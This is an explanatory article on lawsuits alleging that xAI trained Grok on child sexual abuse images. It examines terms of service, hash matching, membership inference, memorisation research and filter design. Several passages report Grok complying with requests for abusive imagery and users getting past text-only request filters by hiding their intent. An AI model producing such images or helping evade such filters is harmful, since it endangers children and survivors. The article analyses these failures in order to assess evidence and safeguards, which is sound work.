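If her hashes did match files in a training dataset, that would be strong evidence, because two different files almost never share a cryptographic hash. Child-protection bodies could check a public dataset for matches, but her lawyers would still have to show that xAI had used it. Checking a private collection on xAI's servers would require access from the company or an insider.

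The complaint's statement that CSAM depicting her "has been found on xAI" may mean only that people found it on X. If her lawyers count public posts on X as a dataset xAI used, then finding her hashes on X and finding them in xAI's dataset would be the same discovery. That would explain why no news report names a dataset. The hash claim would then add little to the claim about X posts, since both would rely on the companies' terms to connect X with Grok's training.

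### What the terms of X and xAI allow

The suit argues that the terms treat anything posted on X as training material, so Grok, in CyberScoop's paraphrase, "likely ingested" any CSAM posted there over the past year. X's terms and policies cover posts on the social network, while xAI's terms cover what people type or upload into the Grok app and website and what Grok generates in response.

X was using public posts to train Grok by July 2024. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that month that X still said on its help page that Grok had "not been pre-trained on X data", even though X had started using public posts for training and for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, found that X used people's posts by default, with an opt-out available since 16 July 2024.

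xAI's own consumer terms changed several times in 2025:

- On 2 January 2025, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) let users opt out if they did not want the company to "use your Content to train our models".
- The February 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* defined "Content" as both what users put in and what Grok produced. It gave xAI a permanent right to use that content for several purposes, one of which was "to improve our products".
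- The June 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* widened this to use "for any purpose". It applied until about 5 November 2025, when the company behind Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* detected a replacement.

X's documents are just as broad. According to ConductAtlas' *X Privacy Policy*, the policy of 15 January 2026 allows the company to use the information it collects, and public information, "to help train our machine learning or artificial intelligence models". X's terms of service give it a licence over users' content that includes "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, found that wording in the version dated 9 October 2026, six weeks after Jane Doe 1 sued. But CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* described the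 licence as already in place when X was preparing its 2026 terms.

The clearest statement about training is in a June 2026 copy of X's help page about Grok, which says X may share public posts with xAI, along with people's requests to Grok on X and the results, "to train and fine-tune Grok and other generative AI models". This supports the plaintiff's argument that xAI was free to train on most of what people posted.

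"Anything posted on X" is slightly too broad, because the same page excludes private accounts and users who have opted out. But the default was to allow training, and most people never change a default. The word "may" is a more serious weakness, because a company's lawyers usually write terms to cover everything it might want to do, including things it never does.

xAI can also point to its rules for users. The April 2026 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* forbids "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activities". That is a reason for a user not to upload CSAM, but it doesn't show that xAI removed CSAM from its training data when users uploaded it anyway.

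### From a post to a trained model

For an abuse image posted on X to affect the pictures Grok makes, all of the following would have to happen:

1. Someone posts the image publicly, from an account that has not opted out.
2. X's screening misses it, or catches it only after xAI has made a copy.
3. xAI copies the picture as well as the words of the post.
4. xAI chooses the picture for training an image model. Developers commonly discard a lot of what they collect because it is too small, duplicated or badly captioned.
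5. The picture gets through whatever filters xAI uses for sexual or illegal content.
6. xAI trains a model on that collection and puts the model into Grok.

The terms permit xAI to do this but are not evidence that it did. There is some evidence for the second step, since the New York Times found in September 2026 that users were still sharing CSAM on X that authorities had already flagged. The third step is less certain than it looks. X's help page lists "public posts" among the data it may share but doesn't mention pictures, and a chatbot can learn a lot from the text of posts alone. Only xAI knows what happened in the later steps.

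The fifth step is especially important for Jane Doe 1 because her images are so well known. A developer could catch most copies of them by comparing files with a hash list, one of the simplest checks available. Her images were among the abuse images least likely to reach Grok if xAI did this competently, but among the most likely if it did no such screening, because so many copies are in circulation.

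More copies make it more likely that at least one got through, even if each had only a small chance. As an invented example, suppose there were 1,000 copies of her images on X and each had a 1 in 500 chance of passing all the later steps. If those chances were independent, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one got through. But they are not independent, since software that recognises one copy of a picture will usually recognise the others. So the probability depends much more on whether xAI checked for known images than on how many copies people posted.

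In a separate suit over sexual deepfakes, a woman alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, doesn't use standard methods to remove sexual and abuse content from its training data, Bloomberg Government reports. She argues that Grok could not have generated the deepfakes if xAI had used those methods.

That argument is weak evidence that the training data contained CSAM. Image models combine things they learned separately, so a model could produce an illegal image even if every picture in its training data was legal. The argument is better evidence that xAI trained on sexual images of some kind, though even a model trained without explicit pictures could learn what a bikini looks like.

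### What xAI has disclosed about its image data

Grok's first image generator came from a German company, Black Forest Labs. In December 2024, xAI replaced it with its own model, Aurora. The company announced that it had trained Aurora on billions of examples from the internet, but it did not publish a list of sources. The sources could include X, public datasets assembled by others, or pages xAI had collected itself. The announcement also did not explain how xAI had removed illegal images.

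According to X's help page, Grok's original training data came from "publicly available sources" and from datasets checked and organised by human reviewers, whom xAI calls AI Tutors. The page doesn't distinguish the data used for Grok's text answers from the data used for its pictures.

Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* (December 2025) is part of an index that grades AI developers on what they disclose. xAI scored 14 out of 100, tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score. The report quotes xAI's privacy policy, which allows xAI to use the images and files that users upload, as well as Grok's output, "to develop and improve our Service".

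xAI has also resisted disclosing more. In December 2025 it sued California over a state law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that this would force it to give away trade secrets. A company with perfectly clean data might bring the same suit, so this isn't evidence of CSAM. But it does help to explain why Jane Doe 1's lawyers have to argue from terms of service.

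xAI has not filled the gap since she sued. Its November statement was about users getting round Grok's safeguards, not about training data.

### Grok's own images as training material

Law360 and Gizmodo both present the claim that xAI trains Grok on its own output as a direct accusation. Gizmodo writes that every piece of CSAM Grok posted was automatically fed back into it, but the passage it quotes from the complaint is conditional: "If such material entered training, its influence likely will persist". Tech Times UK's paraphrase also says only that the material "could" enter xAI's training pipeline. The complaint may make the accusation outright elsewhere, but the reasoning in these accounts is that the terms make Grok's output eligible for training, which does not show that xAI used it.

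xAI might object that X's terms didn't clearly cover Grok's output during the surge of sexual images in December 2025 and early January 2026. CryptoSlate notes that X's 2024 terms did not expressly mention prompts and outputs, whereas the 2026 terms do. This objection would probably not get the company very far. Grok published many of its images as public replies, so they were posts on X like any others.

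Training on a model's own output is common in the industry. Some developers do it deliberately, by having a model generate many examples and keeping the good ones. Others do it by accident when they collect pages from the internet, where AI-generated pictures are increasingly common.

Abusive images could also have entered Grok's training data through user ratings. According to X's help page, X and xAI may train on a conversation that a user rates thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out of training. Developers use such ratings to make a model produce more of what users like. If an offender gave an abusive picture a thumbs-up, fine-tuning on it could make Grok more likely to produce similar pictures. No public evidence shows that this happened, but it is more plausible than a process that automatically feeds every output back into training.

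xAI released Aurora a year before the surge, so the original Aurora can't have learned from those images. They could only have affected a model that xAI trained or fine-tuned later, which is possible because xAI has released newer image and video models since then.

They would also have been a small part of a large collection. The roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days to 8 January would make up less than half of one percent of a collection of a billion images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of apparent children, many of which may have been legal, would be about one image in 43,000. A fine-tuning set is far smaller, so the same images could influence the model much more if they were used there.

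The closest thing to inside evidence is Business Insider's 2025 report *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, which found that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated CSAM in their jobs. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Futurism's *Grok's Populi* reports that twelve of them described sexual content as a regular part of the job and said that some of it was AI-generated CSAM.

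What they saw included user requests for pornographic pictures of children or stories about minors in sexual situations, and staff said Grok had sometimes complied, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit requests*. So by September 2025, three months before the surge, people working to improve Grok were seeing abusive requests and at least some abusive output.

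This makes the recycling claim more believable, because it puts Grok's abusive output inside the process that produces training data. But a company would also be expected to remove such material during human review. Workers told Business Insider that they had a button for flagging illegal content, so that xAI could quarantine it and Grok would not learn from it. It is unknown whether they flagged all of it or whether the quarantine worked. The workers were also describing new requests and AI-generated material, so their accounts are not evidence about Jane Doe 1's decades-old images.

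### Abuse images in other companies' datasets

Researchers and companies have found CSAM in AI training data before. Their findings are not about Grok, but they show how CSAM gets into training data and how often.

The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures that a German nonprofit gathered from the web. Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published the results of a search of the list for CSAM. He started with links that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe and ran the pictures through PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service. He then looked for other entries that closely resembled the matches. Outside organizations, including the Canadian Centre, checked the results so that he did not have to view the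 pictures himself.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and the outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered this a serious undercount because many links had stopped working and hash lists are incomplete. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. The study has since become part of the litigation over Grok. CyberScoop reports that the Tennessee teenagers' expanded suit accuses Stability AI of releasing a model it knew it had trained on CSAM.

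Only about one in every 5.8 million entries was confirmed as CSAM, but at that rate a billion pictures would still include around 170 abuse images. If xAI collected billions of pictures from the open web and didn't filter them, it almost certainly collected some CSAM. It is much less certain that those images would show any particular survivor, although a series as widely copied as Jane Doe 1's is more likely to be included than most. The Stanford study also received a lot of attention a year before xAI released Aurora, so xAI would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

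The rate can be far higher in a collection assembled for its sexual content. NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images from the internet, built for training software to detect nudity. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre announced that it had found more than 120 images of identified or known victims in the dataset. NudeNet had been available to download since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had used or cited it. Apparently none of those researchers had noticed the images, or those who had didn't get the dataset taken down.

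That is roughly one image in 5,800, about a thousand times the confirmed rate in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different methods, but a higher rate makes sense, since a bulk collection of nude pictures will contain a larger share of abuse images than a general collection. xAI has not disclosed whether it sought out sexual pictures to build "spicy mode". If it did, its risk of collecting abuse images was probably closer to NudeNet's than to LAION's.

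In the largest case, Amazon checked the data itself. It sent most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025. The company told Bloomberg that it had compared material from outside sources with hashes of known abuse images and removed the matches before training. It had set its software to accept loose matches, so many of the reports were probably false alarms. Amazon would not say where the data came from, and NCMEC complained that this left police with nothing to act on.

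Amazon's reports therefore can't be read as a count of abuse images, but they show that a company can collect a great deal of suspected CSAM and, by its own account, train on none of it. The same could be true of xAI. It has not said publicly how many of its 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026, if any, came from checks on training data. Such reports would show that abuse images were in the data it collected and that it was catching at least some of them.

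## How could anyone establish what Grok was trained on?

If Grok made a realistic abuse image, that would be weak evidence that xAI had trained it on CSAM. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two even if its training data contains no CSAM. For this reason, they note, child-safety groups advise developers to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

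If Grok never produced such imagery, that would prove just as little, because filters on requests and outputs can hide what the underlying model can make. A near-copy of a particular photograph, made from a written request alone, would be strong evidence that the photograph was in the training data. Without such an output, an expert would have to examine xAI's data or the inner workings of its models.

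### Matching the data against hash lists

The most direct test is to hash every picture xAI trained on and compare the results with the hashes of Jane Doe 1's series. This doesn't depend on any theory of how models learn, and nobody has to look at a picture unless the software finds a possible match.

A matching cryptographic hash would show that a catalogued image was in the collection. But developers usually shrink, crop or recompress pictures before training, so an exact comparison could miss every copy of her images in a processed dataset. The experts would need either the files xAI originally downloaded or perceptual hashes, which can match altered copies.

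Perceptual hashing produces false matches, sometimes in large numbers. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter that its 2025 search of public web data flagged 1,098,047 items, of which human reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon withdrew its reports on the other 99.6%, so most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received that year were mistakes.

The software still had a low error rate. Amazon says in its transparency report that it scanned "billions" of items. If the total was five billion, the software wrongly flagged about one item in 4,600, but only about one in 1.1 million was confirmed CSAM. When CSAM is that rare, even a very low error rate produces far more false alarms than real finds.

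A search for one survivor's images would be much more manageable. Suppose Amazon's list held five million hashes and 500 of them belonged to Jane Doe 1's series. If false matches were spread evenly over the list, a search for her images alone would have raised about 110 false alarms instead of 1.09 million. Trained analysts could check those in a day. (The two list sizes are invented, but the reasoning holds for any short list.)

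xAI may have deleted some of the pictures since training, in which case its records could still help. Developers often compute fingerprints of their pictures to weed out duplicates. If xAI kept perceptual hashes, an expert could compare them with hashes of her series, and if it used a different hashing method from NCMEC's, NCMEC could compute new hashes from its own copies of the images. A list of web addresses would be less useful, because many of the pages will have changed or disappeared.

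Missing files would not necessarily be evidence against xAI, because a company that finds CSAM in its data ought to remove it before training, as Amazon says it did. Federal law also requires a company that reports CSAM to NCMEC to preserve the reported material for a year, so there should be a record of anything xAI reported. But if a company deliberately destroys evidence to keep it from a plaintiff, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost files would have hurt the company's case.

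If the experts found nothing, that would clear only the data they had searched. xAI has released several image and video models, and may have trained each on a different collection of data before fine-tuning it on others.

### Inferring membership from a model's behaviour

If the data are gone, the model may still hold traces of them. Membership inference is a family of tests that use a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. Because training reduces a model's errors on the pictures it learns from, they tend to be slightly lower on those pictures than on similar ones from elsewhere. In the simplest version, a tester measures the model's error on a suspect picture and classifies the picture as training data if the error is below a cut-off.

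A good test of this kind has a high true-positive rate, which is the share of training images it flags, and a low false-positive rate, which is the share of other images it wrongly flags. A looser cut-off raises both rates.

Suppose experts test 1,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training data. A test with a true-positive rate of 16% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 16 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Only 16 of the 61 flagged photographs, or about 26%, would have been in the training data. A better test, with rates of 95% and 1%, would flag 104 photographs, of which 95 would have been in the training data.

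A negative result from the weaker test barely lowers the chance that a photograph was in the training data, from 10% to 9%. Of the 939 photographs the test does not flag, 84 were in the training data.

Researchers increasingly report how many training images a test catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *DIME* (2026), a paper on testing image models, sets that rate at 1% because an accusation about a particular image has to be defensible by itself, however well the test does on average.

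The rates in the weaker example are close to real ones. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. They reworded a suspect picture's caption in many ways, had the model generate pictures from each rewording, and measured how closely the results resembled the original. The results should stay closer to the original if the model was trained on it.

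Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues got far better results on a different kind of model in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025). Autoregressive image models build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The model assigns a probability to every piece, so a single picture gives a tester many measurements. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned with and without the picture's label.

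| Test | Model | Training images caught | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 | 14% to 17% | 5% |
| Qi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 18% | 5% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Most exposed diffusion model | 6% | 1% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Smallest VAR model (autoregressive) | 3% | 1% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Largest VAR model (autoregressive) | 95% | 1% |

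xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora, the company's own image model, as autoregressive. An expert with access to Aurora's internal probabilities might therefore learn more about its training data than the Stable Diffusion results suggest.

I would not expect anything like 95%, though.

The researchers' models had been trained on many passes through ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. xAI trained Aurora on "billions of examples", so any one picture probably left a much fainter trace. The Aurora announcement also doesn't describe the design of the newer models behind Grok Imagine.

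Testing a set of images works better than testing them one at a time, because the weak signals from each image add up. When Qi and colleagues gave their method 30 training images and 30 others, it gave the training set the higher score more than 95% of the time. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed only four images for the largest VAR model, compared with at least 200 for diffusion models. Jane Doe 1's images form a series, so this approach would suit her case, although the signal would weaken if only a few of them had reached the training data.

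### Why a positive result might not convince a judge

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish the false-positive rate of a membership inference test on a commercial model. To measure how often the test would wrongly indicate that Grok was trained on a given picture, you would have to know how Grok would behave if xAI had left that picture out. That would mean retraining the model without it, probably several times, which is far too expensive.

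For comparison, testers usually use pictures they know were not in the training data, such as ones published after training ended. But Jane Doe 1's images have circulated since the early 2000s, and a test that compared them with recent photographs might only detect differences in age, such as the look of early digital photos. A fair comparison would need similar pictures from the same years that never reached the internet. In this case, those would be other abuse images, which only the police and bodies like NCMEC can lawfully hold.

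Even a perfect comparison group can't establish how often a test would be wrong about a particular picture. Suppose a model has, by accident, a 50% chance of making unusually low errors on one picture outside its training data, and no chance of doing so on any other. A tester who tried thousands of other pictures would find no false positives, but if that one were the picture in dispute, the test would be wrong about it half the time.

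Qi and colleagues also tested their method on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, and report that it did well. They took the presumed training pictures from LAION-2B, a large public dataset, and the non-training pictures from photographs posted on Flickr since January 2025. They filtered the two groups until software could barely tell them apart, which answers part of Zhang's objection. But the companies have not published their training data, so outsiders can't confirm that it included the LAION pictures.

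*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an investigator presenting a membership inference test to a judge or jury, and finds that these tests often flag pictures that merely resemble a training image. Such errors would do less damage here than in most cases, because if the test confused two photographs from Jane Doe 1's series, xAI would still have trained on an image of her abuse. But confusing her series with another child's would be a serious error.

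Zhang's argument is a strong reason not to treat a positive result as proof. A civil plaintiff only has to show that something is more likely than not, so a result that falls short of proof could still add to other evidence. But federal judges screen expert methods for reliability before a jury hears about them, and one factor they consider is a method's known error rate, which xAI's lawyers would certainly raise.

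### Recovering memorised images

If a model produces a near-copy of a picture, it is much harder to explain how without that picture having been in its training data. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered such copies from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data, 175 million in all. Images generated from the same caption normally differ because each starts from random noise, so they looked for captions that gave at least ten nearly identical images. They recovered 94 training pictures by their strict measure, and 109 after checking by eye.

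Most of those pictures appeared at least 100 times among the model's 160 million training images. The team found more memorisation in Imagen, a Google model, which reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. It also recovered three unusual Imagen training pictures that were in the data only once. The same search of 10,000 unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion found none. Duplication makes memorisation much more likely, but a large model can memorise a picture without it.

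Later work suggests that extraction is easier than it first appeared. Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered 698 training images from the largest VAR model in only 5,000 attempts, by supplying the start of each image and letting the model complete it. The caveat about ImageNet applies to this result too. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that ordinary, harmless requests can reproduce memorised content, so a user might extract it by accident.

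The risk for Jane Doe 1's images depends on how many copies were in xAI's training data, not how many are in circulation. Removing duplicates before training would have reduced that risk, even if xAI did not recognise the images as CSAM.

If Grok reproduced a photograph, that would not automatically prove that the photograph was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) deals with language models, which can reproduce text they were never trained on because the words are predictable. It recommends comparing the results with similar material from outside the training data. A detailed photograph is much harder to guess than a sentence, so an accidental near-copy is unlikely, but a similar face or bedroom could more easily appear by chance. The tester would also have to rule out the possibility that someone had uploaded the original photograph to Grok.

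Failing to recover a picture from Grok proves little about whether Grok was trained on it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which happens in its outputs. A model could have memorised one of Jane Doe 1's images even if no one has found a prompt that reproduces it.

In Jane Doe 1's case, nobody should look for a prompt that makes Grok reproduce a training image, because a successful extraction would produce CSAM. The method Qi and colleagues used might also produce it, since it generates pictures from descriptions of the suspect image. Tests that use a model's internal probabilities avoid this because they score an existing picture without making a new one, but they require the original image and access to the model, which xAI would have to provide.

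Experts could instead test whether Grok had memorised harmless photographs, such as pictures of buildings or pets, that users had posted publicly on X many times. If Grok produced a near-copy of a photograph that had appeared nowhere else, that would be good evidence that xAI trained on pictures from X, not just the text of posts. This would support one of the steps in Jane Doe 1's argument without anyone handling an abuse image.

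### Who can lawfully run the tests

The federal ban on possessing CSAM has no general exception for research. A narrow defence covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The defence would not help a tester who set out to collect or generate such images.

The same problem affects companies that want to check whether their models can produce CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who says these companies face legal risk even when they sincerely want to improve their models. Arkansas has an exception for such testing, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow federal exception. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to legally protect good-faith work to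 prevent CSAM.

Some researchers use a harmless substitute for abuse imagery. Creţu and colleagues, for example, studied whether models could make pictures of a child wearing glasses. This is a sensible way to investigate how models combine concepts, but it cannot show whether images of a particular child's abuse were in the training data.

Britain has gone further. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), a Home Office minister set out a "technology testing defence" covering tests of AI models for CSAM. *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Greenberg) reports that the government meant it for authorised child-safety charities and technology companies. The minister proposed adding the defence to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April. A British defence would not protect a tester in California,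 and the tests it covers show what a model can make, which is poor evidence of its training data.

Hash matching is the easiest of the tests to run lawfully, because xAI already holds whatever is in its datasets and NCMEC can share hashes with companies to help them search for known images. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill in July 2025 to encourage developers to run such searches. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop a framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data (U.S. Senate, 2025). The framework would also give a court a standard for judging a search.

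### How a court could arrange a search

Jane Doe 1's lawyers cannot simply ask xAI for a copy of its training data, because if their allegation is right, the copy would contain CSAM. xAI would also object that its data are a trade secret and that searching billions of files is too expensive. Judges routinely deal with objections like these, usually by restricting who sees the material and narrowing the request.

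Criminal courts offer a model for the first problem. In federal prosecutions, CSAM stays in the custody of the government or the court, and the defendant's lawyers and experts examine it there. A civil judge could order something similar:

1. xAI preserves its datasets, download records, filtering logs and old versions of its models.
2. xAI states under oath which datasets it used for each image and video model, including for fine-tuning.
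3. NCMEC or another authorised body supplies hashes of Jane Doe 1's series to a neutral expert, under a confidentiality order.
4. The expert runs the comparison on xAI's own computers, so no pictures leave the building.
5. Authorised analysts check possible matches, and the lawyers on both sides receive only the number of confirmed images, the datasets they came from and the dates.

The expert should also hide some harmless test pictures, including cropped and recompressed copies, among the files being searched. Finding no other matches would be good evidence for xAI, at least for the datasets it had disclosed, if the software found nearly all of the test pictures, but very weak evidence if it missed half of them.

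The sworn list of datasets may be the hardest part to get right, because xAI's engineers may not have kept good records of what they used two years ago. Even a perfect search would not establish what Grok was trained on if it covered the wrong datasets. The lawyers could check the list against purchase records, internal messages and testimony from the people who built the models.

Membership inference would make sense mainly as a fallback, if the search found a gap in the data. A judge might reasonably hesitate to order it because its error rate is in doubt and it requires testing the model with the original abuse images.

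### Could xAI remove the images' influence?

Jane Doe 1 is asking for an order that would make xAI destroy CSAM. The Daily Journal describes this as material xAI allegedly generated, and it is unclear whether the request also covers Grok's parameters. If it does not, xAI could comply without changing its trained models.

The law has not settled whether a model that has memorised a picture contains a copy of it, and Nasr and colleagues noted in 2023 that lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about this. A court might accept that a model contains a photograph in some form if it can reproduce the photograph almost exactly. That would be much harder to say if the picture was one among billions and had influenced the model only very slightly.

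Retraining from scratch on cleaned data is the most reliable remedy, but it is expensive and works only if the cleaning is thorough. xAI would have to exclude the original images, altered copies of them and any relevant pictures that the old Grok had made, because any left in the data could influence the new model in some of the same ways. It would also have to retrain each affected model this way.

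xAI may have a cheaper option if the images entered only during fine-tuning. It could return to a version of the model saved before that stage and fine-tune it again without the images. This is another reason for a court to order xAI to keep old versions while the case is pending, even if the court eventually orders their destruction.

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a model without fully retraining it. Some developers divide their data among several smaller models in advance, so that they can remove a picture by retraining only one of them. This is hard to do once a single large model has been trained. Other methods train the finished model further so that it stops producing certain content. They are quicker, but they may suppress the content without removing what the model learned, and researchers have recovered supposedly erased concepts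 from image models.

Checking that unlearning had worked would also be difficult. An expert might run a membership test before and after, but a test that detects one training image in six would miss most of them whether or not the unlearning had worked. Nobody could lawfully check by asking the model to reproduce Jane Doe 1's images.

Regulators have made companies destroy models before. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo app, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission and agreed to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs. The settlement is a useful precedent for the idea that a company may have to give up a model because of how it got the data. But Everalbum agreed to the order, and its models were much smaller than Grok. A judge would probably want firm evidence that xAI's training data contained abuse images before ordering the company to scrap a major product.

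Even complete retraining would not stop a user from uploading one of the old photographs for Grok to alter.

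## Which safeguards does the suit say xAI left out?

A check on uploads could stop someone from giving Grok one of Jane Doe 1's old photographs to alter, if the photograph is on a hash list. Developers can also act when they choose training data, when a user types a request, and after the model makes a picture but before anyone sees it. They can also report what they find to NCMEC.

Jane Doe 1's complaint calls xAI's guardrails "very weak" and says they depart from standard industry practice, CyberScoop reports. The Tennessee teenagers' March complaint, in the separate suit that Lieff Cabraser filed, describes the standard safeguards in much more detail and says xAI used none of them. That claim is overstated, and harder to defend than "very weak," because the same complaint lists written instructions to the model among the standard safeguards and, a few paragraphs later, cites an xAI instruction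 telling Grok not to create CSAM.

### Screening training data and uploads

Besides comparing training pictures with hash lists, a developer can look for uncatalogued abuse images with a classifier, which is software trained to recognise a type of content. Classifiers make mistakes, especially about the ages of older teenagers. A more drastic option is to remove all adult sexual content as well, so that the model has less to combine with what it learns about children.

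Jane Doe 1's complaint, as Ars Technica quotes it, alleges that "the dataset used by xAI" included CSAM depicting her with "longstanding well-known hash values". If that is true, xAI either didn't compare the dataset with lists of known CSAM hashes or did it badly. But skipping that check would not by itself show that the dataset contained her images.

xAI has not said publicly whether it ran one. When Bloomberg Government asked about the January suit, which accuses xAI of leaving sexual content in its training data, the company sent an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies."

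Some developers do find and report such material. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC received over 12,000 reports in 2025 of CSAM that companies said they had found in training data. That figure excludes Amazon's 1.1 million reports, and the committee doesn't say which companies sent the 12,000.

The same hash lists can also screen uploads, which is probably the most relevant safeguard for Jane Doe 1, whose images are already catalogued. The complaint alleges that offenders on online forums discussed making AI-generated CSAM of her and other long-known victims, Ars Technica reports.

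Offenders often give abuse images to AI tools. In 2025, companies sent NCMEC over 145,000 reports of people using generative AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file without a written prompt, and over 30,000 reports of people uploading a file with a written prompt to try to create CSAM. Together, these were more than half of the roughly 330,000 AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon. The categories are rough, though, because companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out.

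News coverage of Jane Doe 1's complaint doesn't mention a specific allegation about upload checks. The March complaint alleges that xAI failed to use several methods, including hash matching. But xAI sent NCMEC over 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025, so it must have had some way of finding such material. The total doesn't show whether xAI used hashes, a text filter or user complaints.

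Hash lists would not have protected the plaintiffs in the March suit, because the people who abused their pictures started from ordinary photographs. Jane Doe 4 and Jane Doe 5, who joined in July, were 11 and 14 in their photographs, according to Lieff Cabraser. Child-protection bodies would have had no reason to catalogue either picture.

### A filter that reads only the request

The main technical argument in Jane Doe 1's complaint is about filters on written requests. The complaint says Grok rejects a request when it detects "clear intent by the user in the phrasing". Someone who hides that intent may get past the filter, which does not reduce the model's ability to make abusive images. The complaint concludes that some CSAM is "effectively" inevitable.

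Words are a poor guide to what a picture will show, particularly when the user is editing a photograph. Most of the information about the result, including how old the person looks, is then in the photograph, which a text-only filter can't analyze.

The claim of inevitability is true but less telling, since some abusive requests will get past any imperfect filter. Suppose, using invented figures, that Grok receives 100,000 abusive requests and the text filter stops 99.9% of them. That leaves 100 abusive images. If a second check examines the finished images and catches 95% of those, five are left. The second check helps so much because an image shows what the user wanted even when the request concealed it. A second text filter would tend to miss the same requests as the first. The argument is therefore a good one against relying on text filters alone, but it does not show that every combination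 of filters would be inadequate.

Part of the public evidence is Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any conversation starts, which xAI publishes. According to the March complaint, the version of 6 November 2025 included instructions to "assume good intent" and not to take certain words for young people as proof that someone was underage. It also contained a statement that there were no restrictions on fictional adult content with dark or violent themes. A separate published prompt included an instruction to avoid creating CSAM, including fictional depictions. Jane Doe 1's complaint also cites the language about young people, if Hetzscholdt's machine-written summary is right.

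xAI therefore had an explicit rule against CSAM. But the instruction to assume good intent settles doubtful cases in the user's favour. That is reasonable when someone asks a medical question or wants help with a novel. It is a bad default for sexual pictures, where a mistaken refusal costs the user very little and a mistaken approval can produce an abuse image.

The prompts don't show everything xAI does. They instruct the chatbot, and the image generator may have private checks of its own. System prompts are also less powerful than the March complaint suggests when it says they "override" whatever a user writes. The model receives them as text alongside the user's request and doesn't always follow them.

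Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her. According to the complaint, as described in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), xAI sent NCMEC a single tip about her, in February 2026, when he asked for an especially violent picture. Lieff Cabraser says the tip included the original, innocent photograph but none of the images Grok had made.

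If that is accurate, it is roughly what one would expect from a system that reacted to the words of one request and never examined the pictures it generated. It is also possible that xAI did examine the pictures but its reporting software attached only the uploaded file. xAI's logs should show which explanation is right.

### Taking the capability away

The March complaint argues that no filter can solve the problem, because a model can combine sexual pictures of adults with what it has learned about children, as Creţu and colleagues also explained. The complaint argues that the only way to be sure a model won't produce CSAM is to stop it from making sexually explicit pictures of anyone, and that xAI's leaders must have known this when they launched "spicy mode".

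But the complaint moves from "cannot guarantee" to "impossible to prevent", and a filter that stops most abusive images is still worth having. A ban on explicit pictures also depends on filters, unless the developer removes the model's ability to make such pictures during training. That filtering is easier, though, because it doesn't require judging anyone's age.

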